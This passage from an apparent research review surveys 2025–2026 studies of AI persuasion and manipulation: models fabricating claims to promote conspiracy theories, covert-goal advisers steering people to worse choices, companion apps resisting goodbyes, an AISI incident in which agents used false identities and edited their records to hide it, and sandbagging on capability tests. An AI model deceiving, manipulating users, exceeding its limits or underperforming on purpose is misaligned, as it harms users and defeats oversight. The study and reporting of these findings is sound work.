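This comes close to measuring the gap in the inequality described earlier, between the best honest message and the best message of any kind. Honesty did not detectably weaken the side that was nearly always right, but it weakened the side that was nearly always wrong by about seven points out of twelve. The researchers recruited participants for each study separately, and those in the third were about eleven years younger on average, so the comparison is not randomised. But the model arguing against the theories did about equally well each time, so the younger sample is unlikely to explain the drop.

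The result also helps to explain why Hackenburg and colleagues gained nothing by telling a model to fabricate evidence about British politics. Most political positions have some real evidence for them, so a model can fill a conversation without inventing any. A model arguing that aircraft trails are part of a secret plot has much less real evidence to use.

Some of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model told to be accurate did not really argue for the theory. Once it began setting out facts, it often ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in these conversations fell by 14.4 points. Where the model did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of the ordinary model's effect, or between 7 and 8 points, probably by paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. Requiring every claim to be true therefore still allows a good deal of misleading persuasion.

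In the fourth study, four newer models had permission to invent evidence:

| Model told to promote a theory | Conversations in which it tried | Claims that were false | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 points |

GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories it had been told to promote, so developers can evidently build a model that resists such instructions. Among the three models that complied, Claude made the smallest share of false claims and changed beliefs the most. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and Claude may simply argue better. Still, a model's persuasiveness does not seem to rise in proportion to its share of false claims, even when it is defending something false.

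### Manipulative tactics compared with a covert goal

Besides making false claims, an AI can depart from rational argument with tactics such as false urgency and appeals to guilt. Akbulut and colleagues at DeepMind tested such tactics in nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people. The studies covered public policy, investment and health supplements, each in the UK, the US and India. Participants either read the one-sided cards mentioned earlier or talked to the AI for at least five exchanges.

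Everyone who talked to the AI was talking to a model with a covert goal, such as getting them to prefer the riskier of two funds. For some participants, the model was also instructed to use specific manipulative tactics. For the rest, it was given no tactics and was told not to invent misinformation or deceive anybody.

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies from the model told to use tactics contained at least one of the eight manipulative cues, compared with 8.8% of replies from the model given only a goal. The table shows the percentage of people who changed their minds, calculated from the researchers' counts. "Changed sides" covers people who began on the opposite side from the AI or the cards. "Grew firmer" covers everyone else, and means moving at least half of the remaining distance towards the end of the scale.

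| Outcome | Cards | AI with a covert goal | AI with a covert goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: grew firmer | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: grew firmer | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: grew firmer | 58% | 50% | 59% |

The tactics made no detectable difference on policy, even though more than three times as many of the model's replies contained cues. In finance, the tactics helped strengthen opinions people already held but not reverse them. In health, they helped do both.

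The health result is the trial's best evidence that manipulation works, but the model told to use tactics may have succeeded partly because it was better at conversation. The model given only a goal did no better on health than a set of cards. Participants found it repetitive and rated its helpfulness at 2.7 out of 5, compared with 3.9 in finance and about 4.3 on policy. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that safety training on health topics made the model follow its instructions rigidly and become dull. Participants rated the model told to use tactics higher, at 3.2. The researchers counted cues only in the policy studies, where they had validated their method, so the health and finance results do not show how many tactics the model used.

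The trial also measured small actions. On policy, 39% of people who talked to the model given only a goal signed a petition supporting its side, as did 40% of those who talked to the model given tactics as well and 34% of those who read cards. In finance, 60%, 62% and 52% respectively put some of a bonus into the investment plan they had chosen. Neither version of the AI changed what people did about health supplements. The tactics did not produce a statistically significant increase on any of the six measures of action.

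Participants in India behaved differently from those in the UK and the US on most measures. For example, they were less likely to become firmer in their views on policy and health but more likely to commit to an action. The researchers pooled participants from all conditions for these comparisons, so the differences could reflect how people in each country respond to such studies, with or without an AI.

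### Which tactics went with a change of mind

The most common tactics in the policy conversations were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and what the researchers call "othering and maligning", attributing bad qualities to another group or unfairly blaming it. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it maligned a group or cast doubt on their sources of information, such as the news media. None of the tactics had a detectable association with what people did.

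If fear and guilt put people off, a model that uses every tactic on a list could lose with some tactics what it gained with others, which would explain why more cues did not mean more persuasion. But nobody randomly assigned the individual tactics. A model may appeal to guilt because the person has already refused, in which case the appeal did not cause the refusal. Policies that make it easier to blame a group may also be the ones on which people change their minds most easily.

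The researchers also ran extra conversations on policy in which a second AI played the participant. When they told the model only to help this simulated person decide, 1.9% of its replies contained a manipulative cue. The figure was 22.3% when the model had a covert goal and 64.5% when it was told to use manipulative tactics. Giving the model a covert goal therefore made cues more than ten times as common, even without instructions to use such tactics.

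This supports part of Omohundro's argument, since pursuing a goal did lead the model towards manipulative methods, but not the idea that a model would choose them because they work best. On policy, the cues that the model added when told to manipulate brought no measurable benefit. When its job is to persuade, a model may simply imitate the many speeches and adverts in its training data that use fear and blame.

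### Advisers that promoted a worse option

Policy questions often have no correct answer, but Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues gave participants decisions that each had one best option and three worse ones. They released the experiment as a preprint, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), then published it in the journal *PNAS* in September 2026 under a new title.

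The 233 participants considered either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a fight with a close friend. The worse options for purchases included a product that did not exist and one with a costly subscription. For emotional problems, they included avoiding the problem and blaming oneself. Participants rated all four options, talked to a GPT-4o adviser for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

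The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three advisers. The first was neutral and aimed to benefit the user. The second had a hidden objective, scored at 100 points if the user came to prefer a particular bad option, 50 for another bad option and zero for the best one. The third had the same objective and a list of manipulation techniques from psychology, including charm, guilt and urgency.

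Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), a summary of the published paper, reports that the advisers with a hidden objective raised the odds of preferring a worse option by roughly 5 to 8 times. The increase was up to 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for emotional problems. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reported in *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users into making bad decisions* (2026) that people chose badly "about five to eight times more often", which confuses odds with frequency. In the preprint, people switched to a worse option about twice as often for purchases and three times as often for emotional problems.

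The list of techniques made almost no difference:

| Result in the preprint | Neutral adviser | Hidden objective | Hidden objective and techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a worse purchase | 28% or 36% | 61% | 60% |
| Switched to a worse way of coping | 13% | 42% | 42% |
| Found the adviser helpful (purchases) | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Suspected an ulterior motive, unprompted (purchases) | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |

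The preprint gives two different figures for the neutral adviser on purchases, but the discrepancy does not affect the comparison between the two manipulative advisers.

Most people who received bad advice still called the adviser helpful, so satisfaction surveys would have missed the problem. In the DeepMind policy studies, people also rated both versions of the AI about 4.2 out of 5 for helpfulness, although both had a covert goal.

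The techniques seem to have made people more suspicious. When advising on purchases, the adviser with the list drew more than twice as much suspicion and was no more persuasive. As with the false deadline in the budgeting app example, the risk of getting caught counts against using such tactics. However, each group had only about 39 people, so the difference in suspicion comes down to roughly six people.

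The small groups also weaken the finding that techniques add nothing. Each group made about 117 decisions, so the margin of error on the difference between the two manipulative advisers was about 13 points either way. A useful advantage of 10 points could have gone unnoticed. The DeepMind trial is more informative here because its margin of error was about 6 points for people changing sides on policy.

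A more basic problem is that the adviser without the list also used tactics. Sabour and colleagues had instructed it to consider the user's desires, emotions and personality, including any vulnerabilities, before choosing a strategy. The DeepMind model with only a goal also used some cues. Both trials therefore test whether a list of methods makes a capable model with a goal better at manipulation, not how manipulation compares with honest argument. The list mostly did not help, perhaps because the model already knows the methods or does not need them.

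The adviser with the list also used mostly gentle techniques. It tried to make the user feel good in 46% of its responses about emotional problems and 30% of those about purchases. Guilt and urgency never exceeded about 5%, so checking only for that kind of pressure would have missed most of the techniques it used.

### Whether hiding the aim matters

In both trials, the AI's aim was hidden from everyone who talked to it, so the results cannot show whether secrecy made the AI more persuasive. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) tested disclosure in an experiment with two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot increased correct choices by over 20 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and reduced them by almost 30 points when it promoted the worse one.

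The chatbot had just as much influence when the researchers presented it as a bank's and disclosed the bank's interest. People paid to steer the choice also had some success, but significantly less. Greubel added, in a statement from the University of Bayreuth (2026), that biased advice could put off even people who would have decided very well alone. Disclosure may work better than it did here where people recognise the conflict of interest and know how to correct for it.

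Honest advice with a hidden aim can also be very effective. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 50 specialists in working out cause and effect from data analysed a dataset with an AI coding agent and recommended a policy. At several points, two choices were defensible, and a coin flip that the specialists did not know about decided which one the agent would favour. The agent made the best honest case for that choice.

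Participants went along with the agent on 86% of the analytical decisions, where chance would give 50%. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. The agent's preference on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, which could have been due to chance.

The specialists were not necessarily wrong to follow the agent, because both options were reasonable and checking each would have taken time. The experiment therefore cannot show that they would have accepted bad advice. But it does show how far an undisclosed preference can spread without lies or emotional appeals. Because the agent's aim was hidden, this was not rational persuasion as defined at the start.

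An AI adviser can also pass on someone else's aim. *The Illusion of Choice* tested systems that look up documents before answering, with misleading sources planted among the documents and instructions to reframe what the system found. This reduced the accuracy of people's decisions by up to 50 percentage points, and the accuracy of AI agents deciding on people's behalf by up to 28. The setting was abstracted and had known correct answers, so the loss of accuracy could be measured. The two manipulations were used together, so the result does not separate the effect of misleading sources from that of slanted presentation.

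### What short trials with small stakes can miss

The conversations about conspiracy theories typically lasted between five and ten minutes. After so short a time, a chatbot that appeals to guilt has little relationship with the person to exploit. The same appeal might be much stronger from a companion the person has talked to every night for a year, or it might finally make the person notice a pattern of manipulation, but none of these trials can show which.

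Ethics rules also kept the stakes low. Sabour's participants made hypothetical choices, and DeepMind's decided what to do with bonuses of a few dollars or pounds. People might check advice more carefully before moving their life savings. But real fraud often works on people who are frightened, lonely or short of money, and researchers can't responsibly create those conditions to exploit them. Sabour and colleagues rightly screened out people with reported physical or mental health conditions, but this removed some of those most likely to suffer harm. Williams and colleagues trained a model that manipulated only a susceptible few, and an average over healthy volunteers could miss a model like that.

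The tactics came from existing lists of ways people manipulate each other. A model that tried millions of messages and learned from what worked might find others that are more effective and harder to name. The researchers gave the models written instructions but did not train them to succeed at manipulation, so the small benefit from tactics applies to prompted models and does not show what training could achieve.

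### Steering and deception that nobody requested

All these persuaders were following instructions, but there is some evidence that models act against users' interests without being told to. Mireshghallah (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, ran 325,000 experiments with 13 AI agents that chose flights, health insurance or graduate programmes for users. Eight of the agents systematically picked more expensive options for wealthier users, even when the requests were identical. The agents could infer wealth from emails unrelated to the task.

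Choosing a more expensive flight for a rich person might be a reasonable guess about comfort. That wouldn't explain why some agents still took wealth into account after the user had asked for the cheapest option. But the agents may have been applying a stereotype learned in training, without aiming to make anyone spend more. The experiments also measured what the agents chose, not whether they persuaded anyone to accept it. The results are evidence of unrequested bias, but only weak evidence of unrequested manipulation.

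A clearer case of deception occurred in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which disclosed it the following month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity challenge that the institute ran 122 times with AI agents using seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the test and took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

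In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code accepted into a public software project. It created several false identities and used them to press a project volunteer to approve the code. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. It used false identities as a means to its goal, much as Omohundro had predicted for his chess robot. The case also fits the results on conspiracy theories. No honest argument could have persuaded a volunteer to accept code that would harm the project, so this approach could work only if the agent misled people. It could also have abandoned the approach, as GPT-5.2 usually did when told to promote a conspiracy theory.

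It is less clear how much the incident implies about ordinary use. AISI had given the agents open internet access, switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going outside the intended task, though agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed. AISI does not know when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it thought everything was part of the exercise.

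Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so their number overstates the number of independent cases. One agent also left instructions online that later agents found and used. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, about a fifth, involved such actions, but that share is not an estimate of how often the model would deceive people elsewhere.

AISI's report seems unlikely to be a publicity stunt to show off powerful new models, though some commentators suspected one, according to Out-Law, a legal news service. The report comes from a government body and describes that body's own failures at length. AISI had no system to watch the agents during the test, and discovered the problem only when its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic.

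## How attachment and usefulness build trust, and what trust does to judgment, 2025 to 2026

In most of the trials described so far, people talked once to a chatbot they had never used before. Someone who uses the same chatbot every day may come to trust it, which here means relying on it without checking. The argument about concealment depends on this kind of trust, since a system with an aim people would reject gains most once they stop checking its work.

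Trust can grow from attachment, when a person feels about the system somewhat as they would about a friend, or from usefulness, when its work keeps turning out well. Either way people check its work less, but only a good record gives them any evidence that checking is unnecessary.

### Companion apps and the moment of goodbye

Apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer chatbots as friends, partners or confidants. Most of their makers earn money from subscriptions, adverts or paid extras, so they gain when people stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what happens when a user tries to leave.

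Researchers tested six popular companion apps 200 times each. A language model played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye, and two of the researchers classified the app's reply. They found at least one manipulative tactic in 59% of the replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai, an average of 37% across these five apps. They found none in the replies from the sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, so a companion app can evidently work without such tactics.

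The audit does not show that the companies planned this. Character.ai, for instance, hosts millions of characters written by its users, and some of those users may have wanted a possessive one. Training that rewards long conversations could also teach a model to act clingy, much as training on approval can teach it to flatter.

To measure the tactics' effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion replied with either a friendly goodbye or one of five tactics, chosen at random. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from an imaginary app and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using it.

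| Reply to the farewell | Share of the apps' manipulative replies | Messages sent afterwards | Time spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 0.23 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Fear of missing out: there is one more thing to say | 16% | 3.60 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Restraint: the character grabs the user's arm | 13% | 1.59 | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Pressure to answer a question first | 20% | 1.46 | 55 seconds | 60 |
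| Premature exit: the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Emotional neglect: the companion needs the user | 21% | 0.93 | 42 seconds | 70 |

Some of the apps' replies used more than one tactic, and a few simply ignored the farewell, which the experiments did not test.

The study's headline figure, that manipulative farewells raise engagement by up to 14 times, seems to refer to the number of messages sent after a hint of missing out. It sounds more dramatic than it is because the neutral goodbye ended the conversation for nearly everyone, so almost any reply that invited an answer would have produced a large multiple. A companion that says it has one more thing to tell you is practically asking for a reply. Participants also said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so they may have been in no hurry to leave.

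When the chatbot hinted that people would miss out by leaving, curiosity explained much of the effect. Anger explained some of the extra messages after all five tactics, because people wrote back to object. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the continued conversations and found that 75% of people repeated that they were leaving, while 43% answered politely, in some cases reassuring the chatbot that it had been good company.

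The last column of the table bears on the argument that manipulation hurts a company when users notice it. Participants rated all five tactics as more manipulative than the neutral goodbye, but only restraint, neediness and pressure to answer made them clearly more inclined to quit the app. The hint of missing out kept people longest and did the imaginary company no measurable harm, so a company that watched only engagement and complaints would have good reason to keep using it.

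These tactics kept users talking for another minute or so, which is far from establishing trust. Hinting that users would miss out worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of chat, so it did not depend on a relationship. Guilt might depend on one, but none of these experiments lasted long enough for participants to form a relationship.

### Four weeks with a friend-like model

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial by researchers at the University of Oxford and AISI. The trial followed 2,028 British adults who talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made five versions of one open model, Llama-3.1-70B, that differed in how strongly they sought a relationship with the user.

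Kirk and colleagues did this with a steering vector, a pattern of activity inside the model that goes with a particular kind of behaviour, in this case joking, simulating emotion, claiming lived experience and showing a personal interest in the user. Adding the pattern to the model's activity makes the model friendlier, and subtracting it makes the model cooler and more formal. Participants could not easily talk the model out of its manner, though they might have if the researchers had only given it written instructions. The researchers also randomly assigned participants to discuss either personal matters or British policy.

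The table gives the average difference between the friend-like and the formal versions, on scales from 0 to 100.

| What participants reported | Friend-like minus formal |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2, within chance |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
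| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |

On average, people saw even the friend-like AI as more of a tool than a friend. They also found it no more useful, so any attachment they felt did not come from better help.

Over the month, people went from finding the friend-like versions 11 points more engaging than the formal ones in the first session to only 4 points more by the twentieth, partly because they came to find the formal ones more engaging. Sadness at the end of conversations rose by about two points a week across all versions, and faster with the friend-like ones. Much of that rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so it may partly be a reaction to the ending. Participants also felt less understood each week, and this decline was faster with the friend-like versions.

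"Attachment grew while liking faded" fits the results for sadness, but not for every sign of attachment. Kirk and colleagues worry most about the 23% of participants who came to like the AI less while missing it more. They estimate that giving 23 people a friend-like version instead of a formal one would lead one more person to show this pattern. Four weeks with a friend-like version did not measurably improve emotional or social health.

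Reliance is the measure closest to trust, since it covers acting on the AI's advice, using its information and wanting to discuss problems with it. The topic of conversation affected reliance about three times as much as the AI's manner did. People who discussed personal matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than people who discussed policy, but rated the AI 4.3 points less helpful. Some of this difference in reliance comes from how it was measured, because someone talking about a divorce has more problems to bring back than someone talking about rail fares. Still, the result suggests that a businesslike tone would not prevent much emotional reliance on a chatbot.

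The trial suggests a problem for developers who train on user ratings, because those ratings usually come from single conversations, when friendliness appeals most. The moderately friendly versions produced the largest effects, and a typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway to that level of friendliness.

### From emotional trust to compliance

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether attached users would do something an AI asked of them, which Kirk and colleagues had not tested. In this small study of trust in the kind of conversation that romance scammers use, 22 people exchanged text messages with two partners for a week. They believed both were human, but one was an AI.

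At the end, participants trusted the AI partner more than the human one overall, most clearly in emotional trust and feelings of connection. The AI's lead on reliability could have been due to chance. Each partner then asked the participant to install a harmless app, and 46% did so for the AI, compared with 18% for the human.

Those percentages represent ten people and four people. The human partners took part as a work duty at a university, after six hours of training, and were not real scammers. They also recommended a different app. Participants sent the AI 70% to 80% of their messages and described it as a good listener. The AI may have done better mainly because it was more attentive than a person with other things to do, but that advantage would carry over to real life, where one program can respond attentively to thousands of people at once.

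People who confide in an AI also seem to be poor judges of whether it is acting in their interest. Nonalgorithmic reports that, in the experiment with advisers that steered users towards worse options, 86.5% of the people discussing emotional problems called the adviser with a hidden objective helpful, nearly the same as the 87.2% who said so of the neutral one.

### The analysts and the coin flip

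According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), professionals who hand work to an AI agent usually assume they still make the decisions that matter. The company's October 2026 trial, described earlier, tested this assumption by using a coin flip to decide what the agent would favour.

The 50 specialists used Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs, to evaluate a farm advice service for a fictional cooperative. The board wanted to expand the service if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4%, and otherwise to close it. But the board had not said what it meant by productivity, and the analysts had to make four choices to get an answer:

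- measure crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost;
- compare how farms changed after joining with how other farms changed, or compare the two groups directly with statistical adjustments;
- estimate the effect on the farms that joined, or on the whole membership;
- count every farm equally, or give large farms more weight.

Both options were defensible each time. According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press, each choice could change the estimated gain by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold.

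KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) explains that hidden instructions told the agent which option to favour, but also told it not to distort the data and to change its view if the data clearly contradicted it.

The analysts went with the agent on 86% of these choices. They picked a given option about 86% of the time when the coin flip made the agent favour it, and about 14% of the time when the flip made the agent favour the other, so Herdagdelen and colleagues put the effect of the agent's preference at 72 percentage points. If nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, the coin flip determined about 72% of the choices, and on the other 28% the analysts would have chosen the same option whatever the agent favoured.

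Having an opinion beforehand did little to protect analysts from the agent's influence. Those who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed.

A separate coin flip decided whether the agent would favour expanding the service or closing it. This moved the final recommendation by only 17 points, and a gap that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time if the agent had no influence. The analysts may have given more thought to the conclusion they had to sign, or they may have felt bound by their own estimate. The agent could still have influenced the recommendation through that estimate. The preferences assigned for the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or close, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory,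 so it needs repeating.

The trial's main formal weakness is that the researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. This matters little for the 72-point effect, which is far too large to come from a convenient choice of method, but more for the borderline results.

### What the agent was worth

Another 11 analysts did the task without AI. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a second Chinese report, says that 55% of their analyses had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent, and that the typical time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it.

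That is six of 11 people and three of 50. A gap this wide is unlikely to be chance, but the 11 were not assigned at random. According to 新智元, they chose to work without AI, and people who make that choice may differ in skill or effort. Anthropic also sells the product. Even so, the agent probably helped, and the analysts had good reason to trust its code.

That makes the result more troubling for the concealment argument than a trial of a bad assistant would be. The agent earned trust on tasks with right and wrong answers, and the analysts seem to have extended that trust to choices where its preference was worthless.

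In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals used the same AI agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to hand in invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, and as a result they finished less of the test.

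In the Anthropic trial, by contrast, IT之家 reports that neither experience, education nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence. Fifty people are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The two findings may also be compatible, since expertise helps people notice mistakes and both options in the trial were defensible.

### Who gets the credit

When Herdagdelen and colleagues questioned them afterwards, the analysts correctly recalled most of their decisions, and over half felt the final recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. But most repeated the agent's arguments when they explained their choices, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

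The 15% is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a person asked to justify a method normally gives the reasons for it, not who first suggested them. An analyst who got a good argument from a colleague would probably leave out the colleague too.

Experts can be sincerely wrong about what influenced them. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment that showed estate agents property listings with altered prices. The agents averaged seven to nine years of experience, but the false prices influenced their valuations as much as they influenced undergraduates'. The students admitted that the price had affected them, while the agents mostly denied it and credited their professional judgment.

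The analysts' clients would be no better off, whichever explanation is correct. A board reading such a report would take the reasons to be a human expert's. Nothing would show that an AI had supplied them, so the board could not know that those were the points to question.

### Why people argue back less

A person who suspects that an adviser is pushing something can argue with it. In the experiments by Tomaino described earlier, people argued less when they believed they were talking to an AI. In the pilot studies, many participants said that an AI cannot really hold an opinion, or that its programming fixes its position.

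Chatbots tend to give way to users too easily, and the agent in the Anthropic trial had instructions to change its view if the data contradicted it. Putting an objection into words also helps a person find out whether it is any good, even against an opponent who will never concede.

In the romance-scam study, people trusted an AI that they took for a human. Labeling it as an AI might protect them, since much of the damage in a scam comes from believing in a person who does not exist. But Tomaino's finding suggests that the same label makes people less resistant to persuasion on ordinary matters of opinion.

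### Honest arguments for an undisclosed preference

According to 新智元, Alex Imas of Google DeepMind called the analysts' trial a classic case of subconscious manipulation. That is hard to establish under the definition DeepMind's own researchers use. The agent made its case without misrepresenting anything or clearly exploiting a mental shortcut. Both options were defensible, so the agent's influence did not make any single choice worse, though whether it reduced the analysts' autonomy is debatable.

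But the agent's influence was not rational persuasion either, because its aim was hidden, so the trial fits neither category.

Someone might reply that the gap is harmless because the quality of an argument depends on its reasons, not on where it came from. Every human colleague also prefers certain methods, often because of where they studied, and nobody calls them manipulative for not announcing this before making a case.

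This is right about the arguments, but the analysts also received the agent's apparent preference, which people sensibly treat as evidence. When a competent colleague recommends measuring yield per hectare, the listener hears the reasons and also learns that someone who understands the problem, and has presumably weighed both options, prefers that one. In the trial, a coin flip had chosen the agent's option, so its preference was worthless as evidence, and the analysts had no way to know. Every statement the agent made could be true and the analyst would still have a false belief about why it favoured that option. That resembles paltering, and checking the AI's claims one by one would not have revealed the problem.

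Ordinary agents get their preferences from training, not from a coin. Those preferences may reflect the good sense of many experts or some accident in the data. Users can't tell which, and the developer may not know either. In that case, the user is in much the same position as the analysts, even though nobody is hiding anything. A demand for transparent goals is also hard to meet when nobody has detected the preference.

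An agent with a real objective could have more effect than the trial's agent did, because the researchers set each preference separately and many of the effects would have cancelled out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the estimate starts exactly at the board's threshold and each of the four choices moves it up or down by one point. If each choice is equally likely to go either way, the estimate ends above the threshold 31% of the time. If an agent wants the service expanded and gets its way on each choice 86% of the time, that figure rises to 90%. Each choice would pass review on its own, and only someone who looked at all four together would notice that they moved the estimate in the same direction.

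### When deference is reasonable

People can't check everything, and a reliable adviser deserves some deference. Researchers who study automated advice usually call reliance on it excessive when a person accepts wrong advice, and insufficient when they reject correct advice. These definitions work for questions that have a correct answer.

For such questions, a simple rule covers much of the matter. Let e be the chance that a piece of work contains a serious flaw, d the chance that a check would find it, and L the hours lost if the flaw goes unnoticed. A check that takes k hours is worth doing when

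e × d × L > k

If 6% of analyses have a serious flaw, as in the group that used the agent, a half-hour check that finds half of such flaws saves time on average only when an unnoticed flaw would waste more than about 17 hours. At the 55% rate of the group without AI, the threshold is about two hours. By this reckoning, the analysts would have been right to check the agent's routine code less than a human colleague's, assuming the figures from the small group hold up.

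The flaw rate has to apply to the case at hand, though. The Transmitter describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without a computer's help. The six most skilled readers became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used the tool. A tool that guides most readers well on most scans can still mislead the best readers on the hardest ones.

AI advice also seems to make it harder for people to notice when they don't know enough to judge. In *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) gave 3,132 people difficult questions, chosen so that the AI's advice was wrong, and let them decline to answer any of them. With that advice available, people almost stopped declining. They were right about a third as often as people without AI, and nearly twice as confident. It made no difference whether they had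 asked for the advice or it appeared on the screen unasked.

Because the advice was always wrong, the experiments do not measure how AI affects accuracy in general. With good advice, answering more questions would have been an improvement. It is worrying, though, that people's confidence rose without any gain in knowledge. Paying people for right answers and penalising wrong ones made them follow the AI less and decline to answer more often, though still much less often than people who had no AI. Carelessness that higher stakes can correct therefore explains only some of the deference.

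Judgment calls are harder because there is no flaw to find. People can reasonably follow the adviser if they know they are doing so and would make the same choice after hearing the best case for the other side. IT之家 reports that the Anthropic researchers suggest having agents present the strongest arguments on both sides or ask for the user's view first. Asking first may not be enough, since so many analysts in the trial abandoned a position they had already taken.

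Deference that is reasonable for one person can also be harmful when everyone does it. According to the same report, the researchers warn that teams using the same model could reach a false consensus, including in AI safety research. If ten teams independently decide a question with two equally plausible answers, the chance that at least eight agree is about 11%. If they all use an agent with the same preference and follow it 86% of the time, the chance is about 85%. Outsiders would take agreement among eight separate teams as strong evidence, even though most of it came from the agent's preference.

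The rule for checking also assumes that flaws are accidental. An adviser with a hidden objective would have no reason to spread its misleading advice evenly. It could do a hundred routine jobs perfectly and slant the one that mattered, and its measured flaw rate would be about 1%. The amount of checking would then have to depend on how much the adviser could gain from each decision, and users can learn little about that from a long record of good routine work.

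## Tests of whether models hide what they can do, 2024 to 2026

Developers also decide how far to trust a model partly by testing it before release. They test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and restrict it more tightly if it scores well. A model that scored low on purpose, as Bostrom had suggested an unfriendly AI might, would get more freedom than it should. By 2024, models were capable enough for researchers to test this idea.

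### Why a low score is hard to interpret

A model that gets 30 out of 100 on a capability test may lack the ability. But the testers may have explained the task badly, safety training may have taught the model to refuse, or the model may be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Evaluators try to separate these explanations by changing one condition at a time and seeing whether the score rises.

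| Explanation | What should raise the score |
|---|---|
| Inability | Only teaching the model something new |
| Poor prompting | Clearer instructions, worked examples, better tools or more time |
| Refusal | Testing a version of the model without safety training |
| Sandbagging | Removing the cost of a high score and changing nothing else |

These checks are less clear-cut in practice than they look in a table. For instance, training a model on correct examples may bring out an ability it was holding back or teach it a new one.

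Refusals are easy to recognise when the model openly declines to help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mentions a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which evaluators can compare with the released model. Half-hearted answers are harder to interpret. A model trained to avoid dangerous biology might answer vaguely without saying that it is refusing, which would lower its score just as sandbagging would. The best way to tell the two apart is to check what changes the behaviour. Trained reluctance should depend on the subject of the question, regardless of the score's consequences, while sandbagging should depend on those consequences.

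Asking a model whether it is sandbagging is not much help. In *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers asked five ordinary open models 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrongly confessed on three questions, and a smaller one on six. The other three models correctly said no every time. A confession is therefore weak evidence of sandbagging, and a denial is no better as evidence against it, since a model that was sandbagging would have a reason to deny it.

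A model's written reasoning can be more useful. *Propensities Please* (2026) counts a question as sandbagged only if the answer is wrong and a second model, reading the whole transcript, judges the error deliberate. This is a sensible way to avoid false alarms, but it will miss a model that underperforms on purpose without writing down why.

### Two invented test results

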